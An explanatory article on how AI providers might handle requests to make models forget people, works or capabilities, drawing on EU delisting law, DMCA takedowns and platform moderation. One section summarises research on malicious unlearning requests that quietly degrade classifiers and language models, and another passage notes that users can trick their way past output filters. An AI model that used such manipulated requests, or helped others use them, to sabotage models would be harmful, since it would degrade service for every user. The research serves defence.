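# Deciding what AI models forget: lessons from search delisting, copyright takedown and platform moderation

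## Removal requests, and what it means for a model to forget

In a removal request, someone asks a search engine, platform or AI provider (a company that develops an AI model or offers it to users) to stop showing or holding something. Individuals send these requests to hide old facts about themselves, rightsholders to stop copies of their works, and governments usually to deal with illegal or dangerous material. Search engines and platforms have handled them since the late 1990s. More recently, requests have also gone to AI providers, whose models can give out a phone number, draw a copyrighted character or explain a dangerous piece of chemistry. Requesters are commonly said to want the model to "forget", but that word covers two quite different operations, and a provider that performs one of them may not address the complaint.

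### Three older regimes

Name-based delisting began with a complaint in Spain. In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia printed two announcements of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. In 2010 a Google search for his name still returned them, although the proceedings had ended years before. He complained to Spain's data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces privacy law and hears complaints about refused requests. The authority let the newspaper keep its pages, because a ministry had ordered the announcements, but it upheld the complaint against Google. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, took the same view in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014).

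The judges reasoned that a search engine has duties of its own because searching a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life, which scattered pages do not. A person can demand delisting even if the page is lawful and they can show no harm. Delisting hides the link from results for searches on that person's name, but the page stays online. The search engine decides first, weighing the request against the public's interest in the information. If it refuses, the person can go to the regulator or a court, which can order the delisting. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, regulators can also impose fines. The judgment does not set out an equivalent way for a publisher or reader to complain that a link should have stayed. *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, Google's public tally, lists 1,728,375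 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses by 16 February 2025. Staff review the requests by hand, and had delisted 51.3% of the addresses they had ruled on.

American copyright law relies on paperwork more than on weighing. Section 512, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), appears in the U.S. Code as *Limitations on liability relating to material online*. A rightsholder sends a takedown notice, a formal complaint that identifies the work, identifies the offending material and gives enough information to locate it. A host or search engine that acts quickly on valid notices, and meets some other conditions, keeps a safe harbour: protection from liability that lasts only while the service follows set rules. A host must also tell the uploader, who can answer with a counter-notice. Unless the rightsholder then goes to court, the host puts the item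 back 10 to 14 business days later. (Otherwise it loses its immunity against the uploader's own claims.)

The regime is optional, and the legal risk of ignoring it has become less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts statutory damages at up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. In March 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled in Cox v. Sony that a service is not liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe. It must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", as quoted in AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement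 Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the rules anyway, for extra protection. That seems plausible, since the Court did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to services that profit directly from infringement they could stop.

Content moderation is the loosest of the older regimes. It covers a platform's decisions to remove, restrict or keep users' posts under the law or its own rules, which usually forbid much that the law allows. Other users or software flag a post, and the platform's staff or classifiers decide whether to delete it, reduce its reach or suspend the account. For years the main risks to the platform were bad press and lost advertisers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, set procedures for these decisions. Anyone can notify a host of illegal content. The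 host must decide with care and give the affected user reasons, even when it acts under its own rules. On all but the smallest platforms, the user can complain internally and then to an outside dispute body. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Other EU and national laws determine what counts as illegal.

### How a model differs from an index

A search index is roughly a very large list. Software visits web pages, records what is on them, and answers a query by ranking the entries that match. To delist a page, the operator attaches a rule to one entry that keeps its address out of the results for a particular name.

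Training software feeds a language model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a large model has many billions of them. After training, the developer could delete the text and the model would work just as well. Gray and Smith (2025), reporting in *Technologist Roundtable* on a meeting between researchers and privacy regulators, explain that deleting a document from the training set has no effect on a model that has already trained on it, which surprises many people who file removal requests.

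A model's weights preserve some training material much more faithfully than the rest. A model has memorised material when it stores it closely enough that someone can extract it. Gray and Smith cite the New York Times's lawsuit over articles that ChatGPT reproduced, and work in which Google DeepMind researchers used targeted prompts to extract verbatim training text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Most of what a useful model learns, though, is generalisation, meaning patterns that it applies to material outside its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, revised October 2025), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, distinguishes observed information from latent information. If a training document gives Susan's phone number, the number is observed information. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's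 house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, Carlos's whereabouts on Thursday are latent information. A model may produce the fact that he will be in Philadelphia even though no document contains it.

The training data are a poor guide to what a particular model can reveal. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Models in the dark* (2026) that a model can fail to retain a fact that was in the data, and can infer or invent one that was not. Like the CNIL, France's data protection authority, they conclude that a provider has to examine the model itself when a request arrives. Whether a model "contains" personal data because it can produce a fact is legally unsettled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, holds that personal data may remain absorbed in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to produce such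 data. Gray and Smith deliberately take no position on this question.

A model can also reach the same answer through retrieval. Many AI products look up web pages or documents while answering and add the text to the model's input for it to write from, which leaves the weights unchanged. A chatbot that mentions Costeja's old debt may have learned the announcement in training, or it may have just fetched the page from the newspaper's archive, and the two cases call for different remedies. A provider can block a retrieved page by its address, much as a search engine delists a link, but this doesn't change the weights. If the provider instead retrains the model without the announcement, the next lookup can bring it back. Bogen and colleagues describe this problem for facts that users type into a prompt, where a model can reason from the supplied text as if it had never lost the information.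 Researchers call this effect "ununlearning".

### Removal from the model and suppression

Bogen and colleagues base their paper on the distinction between removal and suppression. Removal means changing or retraining a model's weights so that given training data no longer influence them. Suppression means keeping certain content out of the model's outputs, whether or not the model still contains it. Methods that attempt either without full retraining are usually called "unlearning", and the shared name obscures the difference. Unlearning research grew rapidly from around 2016 as an attempt at removal, prompted by the GDPR's right to erasure. After generative models arrived, with their open-ended outputs, researchers began to use the word for suppression too.

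A developer cannot delete a document from a trained model like a row from a database. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and each weight is shaped by many examples, so nobody can isolate the part that belongs to one document. The training dataset does behave like a database, so a developer can remove documents from it and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but it discards all the earlier training, is often prohibitively expensive for large models, and works only on discrete pieces of data. A developer can delete an image file, but a character such as Spiderman is spread across many files that are hard to identify. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him that anyone can find would still leave photographs of children in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue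 might work, but it would do a lot of other damage.

Even after a developer retrains a model, its outputs may still contain what the requester objected to. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. That example is hypothetical, and the event is improbable for any single number, but Bogen and colleagues also give a real case. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which kept unlicensed copies of Disney's artwork out of the training data. But the licensed pictures included people's own snapshots, some with Mickey Mouse in the frame, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey on request. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that excluding material from the training data doesn't guarantee its absence from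 the outputs. The equivalent problem for people is more troubling, because a model trained without a woman's medical records, but with the records of similar people, may infer her illness once a user supplies her address and age.

Suppression targets a model's outputs directly. A developer can train the model further so that it avoids certain content, or add an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or edits answers before the user sees them. Both are cheaper than retraining and can reach latent information, which removal cannot target, but neither makes the unwanted output impossible. A filter also needs some representation of what it blocks, such as Spiderman, and to block a person's details, the provider may have to keep them on file. The researchers at the July 2025 meeting agreed that most developers nonetheless relied on filters, and that developers were not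 routinely retraining models or editing weights in response to requests.

At least one expert at the meeting thought filters were not good enough, because users can trick their way past them, so what a model stores matters whatever it normally outputs. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can serve as more than an emergency measure under the GDPR, since they leave the data in place. Bogen and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that in many cases the parties mainly care about suppression. Whether suppression is enough depends largely on the complaint. Someone who does not want strangers to learn her phone number needs suppression, and removal alone might not help her. A filter does not help someone who objects that a company trained on her data without consent. For child sexual abuse material in a training set, removal may be necessary but not sufficient.

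In these terms, delisting is suppression. The report of Costeja's debt stayed in the newspaper's archive, and Google stopped linking to it in searches for his name. Bogen and colleagues also see this resemblance, which gives AI providers a respectable precedent for filtering. But the precedent does not fully fit, because the newspaper had its own legal reason for publishing the page. An AI provider both holds the weights and serves the answers, so it cannot cite another party's right to publish as a reason to keep the data.

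### People, works and capabilities

Requests to AI providers come in three kinds, according to what the requester wants removed. The first kind concerns information about a person. For example, a woman might ask a provider to stop its chatbot from giving her phone number to anyone who asks. Hers is close to the easiest case because a phone number is a definite string. A request to stop a model from saying or guessing things about someone's health has much vaguer limits. European search delisting is the obvious precedent for requests about a person.

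A request about a work might come from a film studio that wants an image generator to stop drawing Spiderman. Section 512 is the nearest precedent, but a takedown notice normally concerns a particular file, while the studio's complaint covers pictures that do not exist yet. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas or facts. Courts ask whether a new picture is "substantially similar" in its expression, and nobody has turned that test into a formula that software could apply. Some pictures will be parodies, which the law may well permit.

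A request to remove a capability targets something the model can do. A government might ask, for example, that a model be unable to explain how to synthesise a toxic molecule. There may be no offending document to remove, since, as Bogen and colleagues observe, an ordinary high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a model that knew no chemistry. The danger also depends on the user, because one harmless-looking detail may be all an expert lacks, while a beginner could do nothing with the whole recipe. Platforms have long removed posts with bomb-making instructions, but this is only a partial precedent, because moderators judge text that already exists and a capability request covers every text the model might write.

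### Where the older practice stops fitting

Both legal regimes for search engines depend on the material having an address. People who ask Google for delisting list web addresses, and a takedown notice must say where the material is. A fact in a model has no address, so a person writing to an AI provider can usually offer only a prompt and the answer it produced. The provider can't simply look the person up in the model, because measuring the influence of one training example on a model remains an open problem. The CNIL, as quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, accepts that in the general case a controller cannot at present identify a particular person within a model. Grasshoff and colleagues worry that companies could use this as a standing excuse. Providers can search the training data instead, but this is messy because the documents are seldom sorted by the person they concern and people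 write the same street address in many ways.

Chatbot outputs also vary from one prompt to the next. Search results change too, but an operator can check whether a given link appears for a name. A chatbot usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can produce a home address one time and a refusal the next, and a small change of wording can have an even larger effect. A screenshot attached to a request may therefore be genuine but impossible to reproduce. For the same reason, nobody can certify that a removal has worked with a yes or no. Gray and Smith record one expert's view that tests of a system's behaviour yield a percentage, the chance that it will behave as intended. Even then, the tester must decide whether to count word-for-word copying, close paraphrase or any statement of the fact.

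Copies make removal harder. Web pages are copied too, and the CJEU gave this as a reason for letting people go straight to the search engine, through which most readers found the copies. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers is in a similar position and can make the change in one place. If it gives the weights to business customers, the GDPR requires it to tell them about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. With an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can keep and alter, the provider only has to take reasonable steps to inform others. Even those steps may reach very few people. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models, for example, more than a billion times. Many recipients then train the model further or combine it with others. Grasshoff and colleagues call the results "models in the dark", because the person concerned, and often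 the original developer, cannot see who has them. Published weights also do not include a filter, so whoever runs a copy has to add one.

Finally, a removal request to a model provider has no uploader to oppose it. A host that receives a takedown notice can pass it on to the uploader, who has a reason to fight back. Section 512 already has a gap here, since its duty to notify and restore covers hosts with subscribers but not search engines that drop a link. For models the gap is total, because the provider gathered the training text itself, from authors who mostly do not know it is there, and so there is nobody to send a counter-notice. The provider may also have no safe harbour, because the one for hosts covers material stored "at the direction of a user", a phrase that does not fit model weights well. The Cox ruling helps a provider against claims about what its users do, but not against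 a claim that the provider itself infringed. These conditions push a provider towards granting requests. People who would have wanted the suppressed answer, such as a biographer or a parodist, will often have no way of knowing that a request was the reason they did not get it.

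## Receiving requests and screening out false ones

An AI provider has to catch false requests itself because no opposing party will object to them, and the request form is its first chance to do so. Search engines and platforms have used such forms for years. All of the forms require the requester to identify the material, give a reason and confirm that what they wrote is true, but they differ considerably in how much anyone checks the answers.

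### What the requester has to supply

Section 512 specifies what a takedown notice must contain, and Article 16 of the Digital Services Act does the same for notices of illegal content. Google designed its own form for delisting requests. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a newer form for people who want their details kept out of ChatGPT's answers.

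| | Takedown notice | Google delisting form | Article 16 notice | OpenAI form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The work, and enough information to find the offending copy | Each link, and the name that brings it up | Exact location, such as a web address | Links to chats, and the details that appear in them |
| Reason | Good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use | An explanation for each link | Why the content is illegal | Why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate |
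| Identity | Contact details and signature | Identity document | Name and email address, except for child sexual abuse material | Proof of identity, such as a government ID |
| Declaration | Accuracy, plus authority to act for the owner under penalty of perjury | Accuracy, with a signature | Good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete | None listed |

A takedown notice is the easiest of these requests to fake. The sender doesn't have to prove who they are or that they own the work, and the only statement they make under penalty of perjury is that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. A host that wants to keep its safe harbour has little reason to ask for more proof. A vague notice has less force under the European act, because a notice establishes that the host knew of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal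 examination.

Google's delisting form drew over 12,000 requests on its first day in May 2014, according to Fortune (2014). Applicants had to explain why each linked page was about them, eWeek reported, which can reveal that a page is about someone else with the same name before anyone weighs the merits. They also had to send a government ID. According to International Business Times, they could cover everything on it except their name, and Google promised to delete the copy within a month of closing the case. The form has since become more detailed. A guide from the web host IONOS shows a field for nicknames and stage names and a separate explanation for each link, and *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) lists the country as a required field. Companies usually cannot apply on their own behalf, according to Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview*.

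OpenAI's form uses a link to a chat in place of the web address. The link identifies the content less reliably, because ChatGPT may not repeat the answer and the question may have been leading. OpenAI also asks for any web addresses that appear in the chat, which helps to show whether ChatGPT was searching the web. People without an account can apply, but they still need a chat to link to. Anyone who says an answer is false must send evidence, because OpenAI judges accuracy from what the requester submits and does not investigate disputed facts.

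OpenAI tells applicants that they will need a government ID or some alternative proof, but CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) lets an organisation ask for an identity document only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belong to the person asking. CNIL's rule suits most requests. An impostor who gets a private phone number suppressed does little harm, and routinely demanding passports leaves the provider with copies of documents from people who wanted it to hold less data about them. Doubt is reasonable more often when someone wants a conviction or a professional record hidden. Even then, the provider loses nothing by letting people cover the irrelevant parts of the document, as Google once offered.

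### Working out where an answer came from

A reviewer can weigh a search delisting request as soon as it arrives, but for a request to make a model forget something, the reviewer first has to find out whether the model memorized the answer, retrieved it or made it up.

CNIL divides this work between the developer and the person making the request. The developer should tell people what to send, and may ask for the prompts they believe reveal their data. For example, a public figure could ask the model to complete part of their online biography. The developer should also keep its own list of carefully chosen prompts and run them with the person's details. If it still has the training data, it can first look for the person there, perhaps through an index of the web addresses it scraped, and then test whether the model reproduces the material. It should make clear whether it has interpreted the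 request as being about the training data or the model. If its tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends that it tell the person so.

The prompts on that list should ask for a person's details by name and also ask whom those details belong to. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a study of unlearning in models that handle both images and text, found that a model may fail to give a person's attribute when asked by name, yet still name the person when given the attribute. A stranger with a phone number would ask the second kind of question to find out whose it is.

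Retrieval is the easiest of the three sources to establish. Staff can repeat the prompt with web search switched off and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Sometimes the source is a collection of documents that a business customer has attached to the model, and CNIL would then send the person to that customer. Staff should also rule out the user's own history, because many assistants store notes from past conversations, and an answer about someone's illness may repeat what the user typed last month. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that the settings for this "memory" do not govern what the model learned in training.

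It is much harder to tell whether a model has memorised a fact or made it up. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a model can arrive at a correct answer: it memorised a record, inferred the trait from context, combined indirect clues from its training data, or fell back on what is common in the population. The output looks the same in every case. A correct answer is stronger evidence of memorisation when the fact is hard to guess. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, so a correct one points to the training data. A correct native language is weak evidence if the person's name suggests it. In the paper's user study, participants who thought their name revealed their background reported 50.3% accuracy, against 28.4% for the rest. High confidence doesn't prove memorisation either, since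 models asked about people who do not exist confidently produced "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

WikiMem, the dataset and method that Staufer published in 2025, turns the question into a ranking. It covers 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and has more than 5,000 sentence templates for them. To test whether a model connects Simone de Beauvoir with Paris, the tester completes a sentence about her birthplace with the true city and with 100 wrong ones. The tester then computes each version's negative log-likelihood (NLL), a number that is low when the model assigns the words a high probability. "Paris" might be probable after any French-looking name, so the score corrects for that:

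score = average NLL after similar-looking names − NLL after the real name

The similar-looking names are scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". If the true value scores higher than all the wrong ones, WikiMem counts the association as memorised. Staufer's full formula also corrects for a generic "this person", but that term cancels out at the setting he uses.

Staufer ran the test on 15 models and 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one, using five basic properties and eleven phrasings of each. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models, the average memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the others, on a strict count based on consistency across phrasings. If success with any one phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people rises above 80% on every property. Staufer suggests that this lenient count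 may be enough for legal purposes, since the GDPR covers data that someone could retrieve by reasonably foreseeable means. A provider that adopts the strict count will therefore turn away people who might have a case in a regulator's view.

The method is better suited to a provider's internal checks than to proving a complaint. It gives the model the true answer, so a fact can rank first without turning up in an ordinary conversation. Everyone in the sample also has a Wikidata entry, unlike most people who might write to a provider. Staufer and Morehouse addressed this second limitation with a version for commercial chatbots, in which the model completes a word from its first two characters. Across 303 EU residents, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of 50 features, including gender, native language and eye colour. Fewer than 3% of participants chose to test their phone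 number or a medical condition, although respondents to an earlier survey had been especially worried about both. A form that requires such details up front may deter the people whom exposure would harm most.

Staff also have to test the version of the model that the public is using. *aiXamine* (2026), a safety benchmark, includes attempts to extract email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails. GPT-4o scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting the simplest prompts, but the newer GPT-5 scored 11.5. A clean result from an older model therefore doesn't justify rejecting a request about a newer one.

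### Where ordinary intake fails

Many failures in handling erasure requests have nothing to do with machine learning. In 2025, 764 organisations across Europe answered questions from 32 data protection authorities about how they handle such requests. The European Data Protection Board pooled the answers in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) and rated overall compliance as average.

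Seventeen of the authorities found organisations with no procedure, or with an incomplete or neglected one. Untrained staff may not recognise an erasure request, so it never reaches the right team and the deadline passes. One organisation believed that the right to erasure did not cover personal data in emails. Others treated closing a user's account as erasing the data. Thirteen authorities reported that organisations gave people too little information, for instance about whom to contact or about a delay. More than a dozen found problems with how organisations used the legal exceptions, which some applied automatically without looking at the individual case. The other recurring problems were unclear retention periods, data left in backups, and "anonymisation" that only partly masked the data.

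The sample is unbalanced. The authorities had contacted 7,943 organisations, more than half of the replies came from public bodies, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years. Larger organisations, which get more requests, tended to have better procedures. A big AI provider should therefore do better than average, but its job is also harder, because its staff must recognise a request about a model even when the person calls it a complaint about a wrong answer.

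AI providers could directly adopt several of the good practices that the EDPB collected. Some organisations acknowledge each request with an expected reply date, track the share they answer within a month, and send fake requests to check whether their own staff follow the procedure. The advice on backups is that an organisation that cannot safely edit a backup should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again after restoring it. An AI provider needs the same kind of record whenever it trains a new model on old data.

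### False notices

In 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. Within days the article had disappeared from Google's search results. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* recounts that a sender called "US Hub" had filed a takedown notice accusing Press Gazette of copying an article in The Verge word for word. The Verge's article was a different piece about Google's efforts against manipulative search practices. Google also delisted a follow-up by Search Engine Land after a second notice. The Press Gazette article was back in the results by 31 March, but it had probably been missing when public interest peaked. Press Gazette did not establish who was responsible.

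The information required in a notice would not have exposed the lie, but anyone who opened the two pages would have seen it. Techdirt thinks ten seconds would have been enough. A more careful cheat copies the target article onto another site, backdates the copy and complains as the supposed original author. The texts then match, so the reviewer needs outside evidence of which came first, such as the earliest capture in a web archive.

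Other abusers rely on volume. In a lawsuit filed in California in November 2023, Google accused two men of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google alleged that they were trying to remove competitors from its search results and that some of the notices impersonated well-known companies. Delisting attracts automated requests too. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that in July 2017 the company stopped counting spam requests in its public totals because they inflated the figures. But volume alone doesn't prove abuse, since a thousand requesters once accounted for 16% of all delisting requests.

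The American penalty for a false notice is weak. Section 512(f) lets the injured party sue anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, and recover damages and legal fees. The victim has to find the sender, pay for a lawsuit and prove what the sender knew. In Lenz v. Universal Music, the federal appeals court for the western states made that proof harder by holding that a sender who honestly believes the claim is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. Google can afford to bring such a case against people abroad, but a small publisher whose article disappears for a week usually cannot.

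Article 23 of the Digital Services Act works without a lawsuit. After a warning, a platform must suspend, for a reasonable period, the processing of notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform considers the number of bad notices, their share of the total, their gravity and, where possible, the sender's intentions. The rule is easy to apply and would work against someone who keeps sending bad notices from the same account, but it doesn't compensate anyone harmed by them. It would not have helped Press Gazette, because it doesn't punish a first offence and a sender with 65 accounts can spread the notices across them.

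Neither rule fits a model provider well. Section 512(f) covers misrepresentations made under section 512, which may not apply to model weights, and Article 23 binds online platforms. Under the GDPR, a provider can refuse requests about personal data that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it must be able to show that they are. It normally has a month to reply, and two months more for complex cases, which is longer than a host has to act on a copyright notice. The provider therefore has time to open the pages, check the dates and run the prompts before suppressing anything.

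### Requests that damage the model

When a provider acts on a false request by filtering, it hides something that should have stayed visible. Using unlearning instead can also harm the model for everyone else. Most unlearning methods train the model further on a "forget set" of examples it should forget, and researchers commonly assume that the requester supplies this set honestly.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They submitted requests for image classifiers to unlearn pictures that looked like real training pictures but had small, deliberate alterations. An attacker with full access to the model reduced its accuracy on ordinary test images after unlearning to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. An attacker who could only query the model reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%.

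The researchers then tried six ways of checking a submitted picture against the training data, but none filtered out the malicious requests without blocking many honest ones. A check has to allow for innocent differences, such as those in a recompressed copy, and the attacker's changes could be smaller than these. A safer procedure is to use the submission only to find the closest match in the provider's own stored data, and to unlearn that match. An attacker can still do harm by choosing which genuine pictures to have removed. In the worst case Huang and colleagues found, removing ten well-chosen pictures produced a 30.9% error rate on the remaining data, compared with 3.8% for a normal set of ten. They tested only image classifiers and one family of unlearning methods, and they considered the immediate risk low because unlearning was not yet widely used.

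Language models have the same weakness. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* that a manipulated request can quietly make a language model less useful to other people. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to screen for, in which the requests never mention the real target, but carrying them out damages the model's knowledge of it. Checking the truth of every request would not catch this attack, so a provider also has to test the new version of the model on unrelated subjects before releasing it.

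Providers can reduce the danger by accepting less information from requesters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, propose that people supply only a name and, if necessary, a short description. Their system, MAGE, then questions the model repeatedly about that person, keeps the details that recur, uses them to find more, and writes the forget set from the results. This spares requesters from uploading the sensitive text they want removed and means the provider doesn't have to train on files submitted by strangers.

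In one test of MAGE on famous people, the model's score on questions about the target fell from 0.68 to 0.33, a larger drop than with forget sets built from Wikipedia, but its score on neighbouring facts also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. Recurrence is also an unreliable sign of memory, because models readily repeat default guesses about people who do not exist. If a private person shares a name with a celebrity, MAGE might mostly collect facts about the celebrity. Its central precaution is still sound: the provider should use whatever a requester sends to help find the material, but should not train on it.

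### One request, two people with the same name

Suppose Maria Huber, a teacher in Graz with a common Austrian name, complains that a chatbot told a parent she had been convicted of fraud. She attaches a screenshot. Staff acknowledge the request and log the date, because the one-month period has started. They ask for the chat link or the exact prompt, and for details that distinguish her from others with her name.

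Staff run the prompt 20 times with web search on and 20 times with it off. With search on, 14 answers mention fraud and cite a newspaper report about a Maria Huber convicted in 2019. With search off, none does. The system appears to be retrieving a real report and attaching it to the wrong woman. The 20 clean answers are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model that produced the accusation one time in ten would still give 20 clean answers about one time in eight. They therefore also try other wordings, including the reverse question of which Maria Huber committed fraud.

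The teacher could be lying, since a person with a real conviction has an obvious motive to blame a namesake. The doubt is reasonable here, so staff may ask for a document. The newspaper gives the convicted woman's age as 58. The teacher sends a copy of her identity card with everything covered except her name and year of birth, 1991. Staff record the mismatch and delete the copy.

If the accusation had also appeared with search off, the diagnosis would have taken longer. Staff would ask the same question about a Maria Huber in other towns and about invented people. If the accusation appeared for them too, the model would probably be inventing it. If it appeared only for the name "Maria Huber" with no other details, the model might have memorised the other woman's case. Adding "teacher in Graz" to the prompt separates the two women but also distorts the test. Staufer found that extra true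 facts about a person lowered the measured memorisation, and Staufer and colleagues warn that context can steer a model towards stereotypes. Staff should therefore test with and without the added description.

The file sent for a decision should describe the target narrowly, as the false link between this teacher and that conviction. If staff instead log it as a request to block "Maria Huber", they may hide accurate reporting about the other woman and stop the model from answering questions about anyone else with that name, as ChatGPT's name blocks did in 2024.

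## Deciding requests about people

When a request targets true information about a person, deciding whether to grant it means weighing that person's privacy against other people's interest in finding the information. European regulators and courts have been refining this test for search engines since 2014, and OpenAI has borrowed most of it for ChatGPT. The test is less useful when a model has made the information up, and it assumes a remedy that a model may not be able to provide.

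### The test for search engines

Under the *Google Spain* judgment, the person's rights usually prevail unless something, such as their role in public life, gives the public a stronger interest. The judgment gave Google little guidance on applying this general rule. Six months later the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published 13 criteria, none decisive alone, in *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice … Judgment* (2014). The authorities wrote these for handling complaints about refused requests, but Google aligned its own criteria with them.

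Someone who was under 18 when the page appeared has a strong case for delisting. Politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually have a role in public life, which weakens their case. The authorities suggest asking whether letting people find the information by searching for the person's name would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct. Information about health and family normally stays private, even for a public figure.

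Other criteria concern the information. A page about someone's current work is more likely to stay listed than one about their private life or a job they have left, and a report from 15 years ago may matter less than one from last year. Information about health, sexuality or religion is more likely to be delisted. Unpleasant opinions often stay listed, but a false statement presented as verified fact is more likely to be removed from the results. Pages about minor, old offences are more likely to be delisted than pages about serious, recent ones. The reviewer also considers whether a journalist wrote the page or a law required its publication, but neither is decisive, because the search engine needs its own justification for showing the link. Evidence of harm is a strong reason to delist, but it isn't required.

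Google also convened an advisory council, which reported in February 2015. SC Magazine listed the council's four criteria: the person's public role, the nature of the information, its source and its age. The regulators' list already included all four. SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) pointed out that the report had no legal standing. According to Härting (2015), in *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on “Right to be Forgotten”*, all but three members added a dissent.

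The GDPR then shifted the burden of proof to the search engine. Under the older directive, a person objecting to a link needed "compelling legitimate grounds". Now they need only point to their particular situation, such as trouble finding work, and the search engine must delist unless it can show compelling grounds for keeping the link. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) describe this as a presumption in the person's favour. The GDPR lists six grounds for erasure and five exceptions, but most of the exceptions rarely apply to search engines. The one that usually matters is freedom of expression and information.

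The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives some easy cases. A search engine should delist a staff directory that still names someone who left the firm ten years ago. It should usually delist an embarrassing forum post that someone, now an adult, wrote at 14. It may refuse a senior official who wants to hide a recent corruption scandal involving their office.

### Sensitive facts and disputed facts

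EU law generally forbids organisations from processing data about people's health, religion, politics or sex life, and restricts data about criminal proceedings. In *GC v Google* (2019), the CJEU had to decide how those rules apply to search engines. The case involved four people whose delisting requests Google had refused. A former local candidate objected to a satirical video about an alleged affair with a mayor. A former public relations officer for the Church of Scientology objected to an article about a member's suicide. One man wanted to hide reports of a party-funding investigation that had ended in his discharge, and another wanted to hide reports of his seven-year sentence for sexually assaulting children. CNIL had sided with Google each time, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest ‘Right To Be Forgotten’ Cases*.

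The judges held that the restrictions apply to a search engine only once someone asks it to delist a link. It can then keep a link to sensitive data only if showing the link in results for the person's name is "strictly necessary" for other people's freedom of information. For reports of an early stage of criminal proceedings, the search engine must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed, the person's public role and past conduct, and the consequences for them. Even if the link stays, the search engine must order the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the outcome first. The judges left the French court to decide the four individual cases.

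In the 2022 case TU and RE v Google, two managers of an investment group said that articles criticising the group's business model were wrong, and Google replied that it could not tell. The CJEU's press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), states that the requester must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only supply evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need a court judgment against the publisher. The search engine does not have to investigate for itself. If the evidence is good enough, it must delist, and freedom of expression no longer counts against delisting. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, it can refuse, but it must warn its users about any regulatory or court proceedings over the content that it knows of.

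The burden of proof therefore depends on the complaint. A person who says a page is false has to prove it. If the page is true but the person has a valid objection to it, the search engine has to justify continuing to show it. A reviewer who always puts the burden on the requester will refuse too many requests.

The managers also objected to thumbnail photographs in Google's image results. The judges required a separate assessment of these, because a thumbnail appears without the article that explains it. The search engine's operator must judge the picture's value from what the results page shows, including any text displayed directly with it. A chatbot's one-sentence summary of a long article similarly loses context, so by analogy a reviewer should judge the sentence the user reads, even if the full article would have been fair.

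### Google's first five years of decisions

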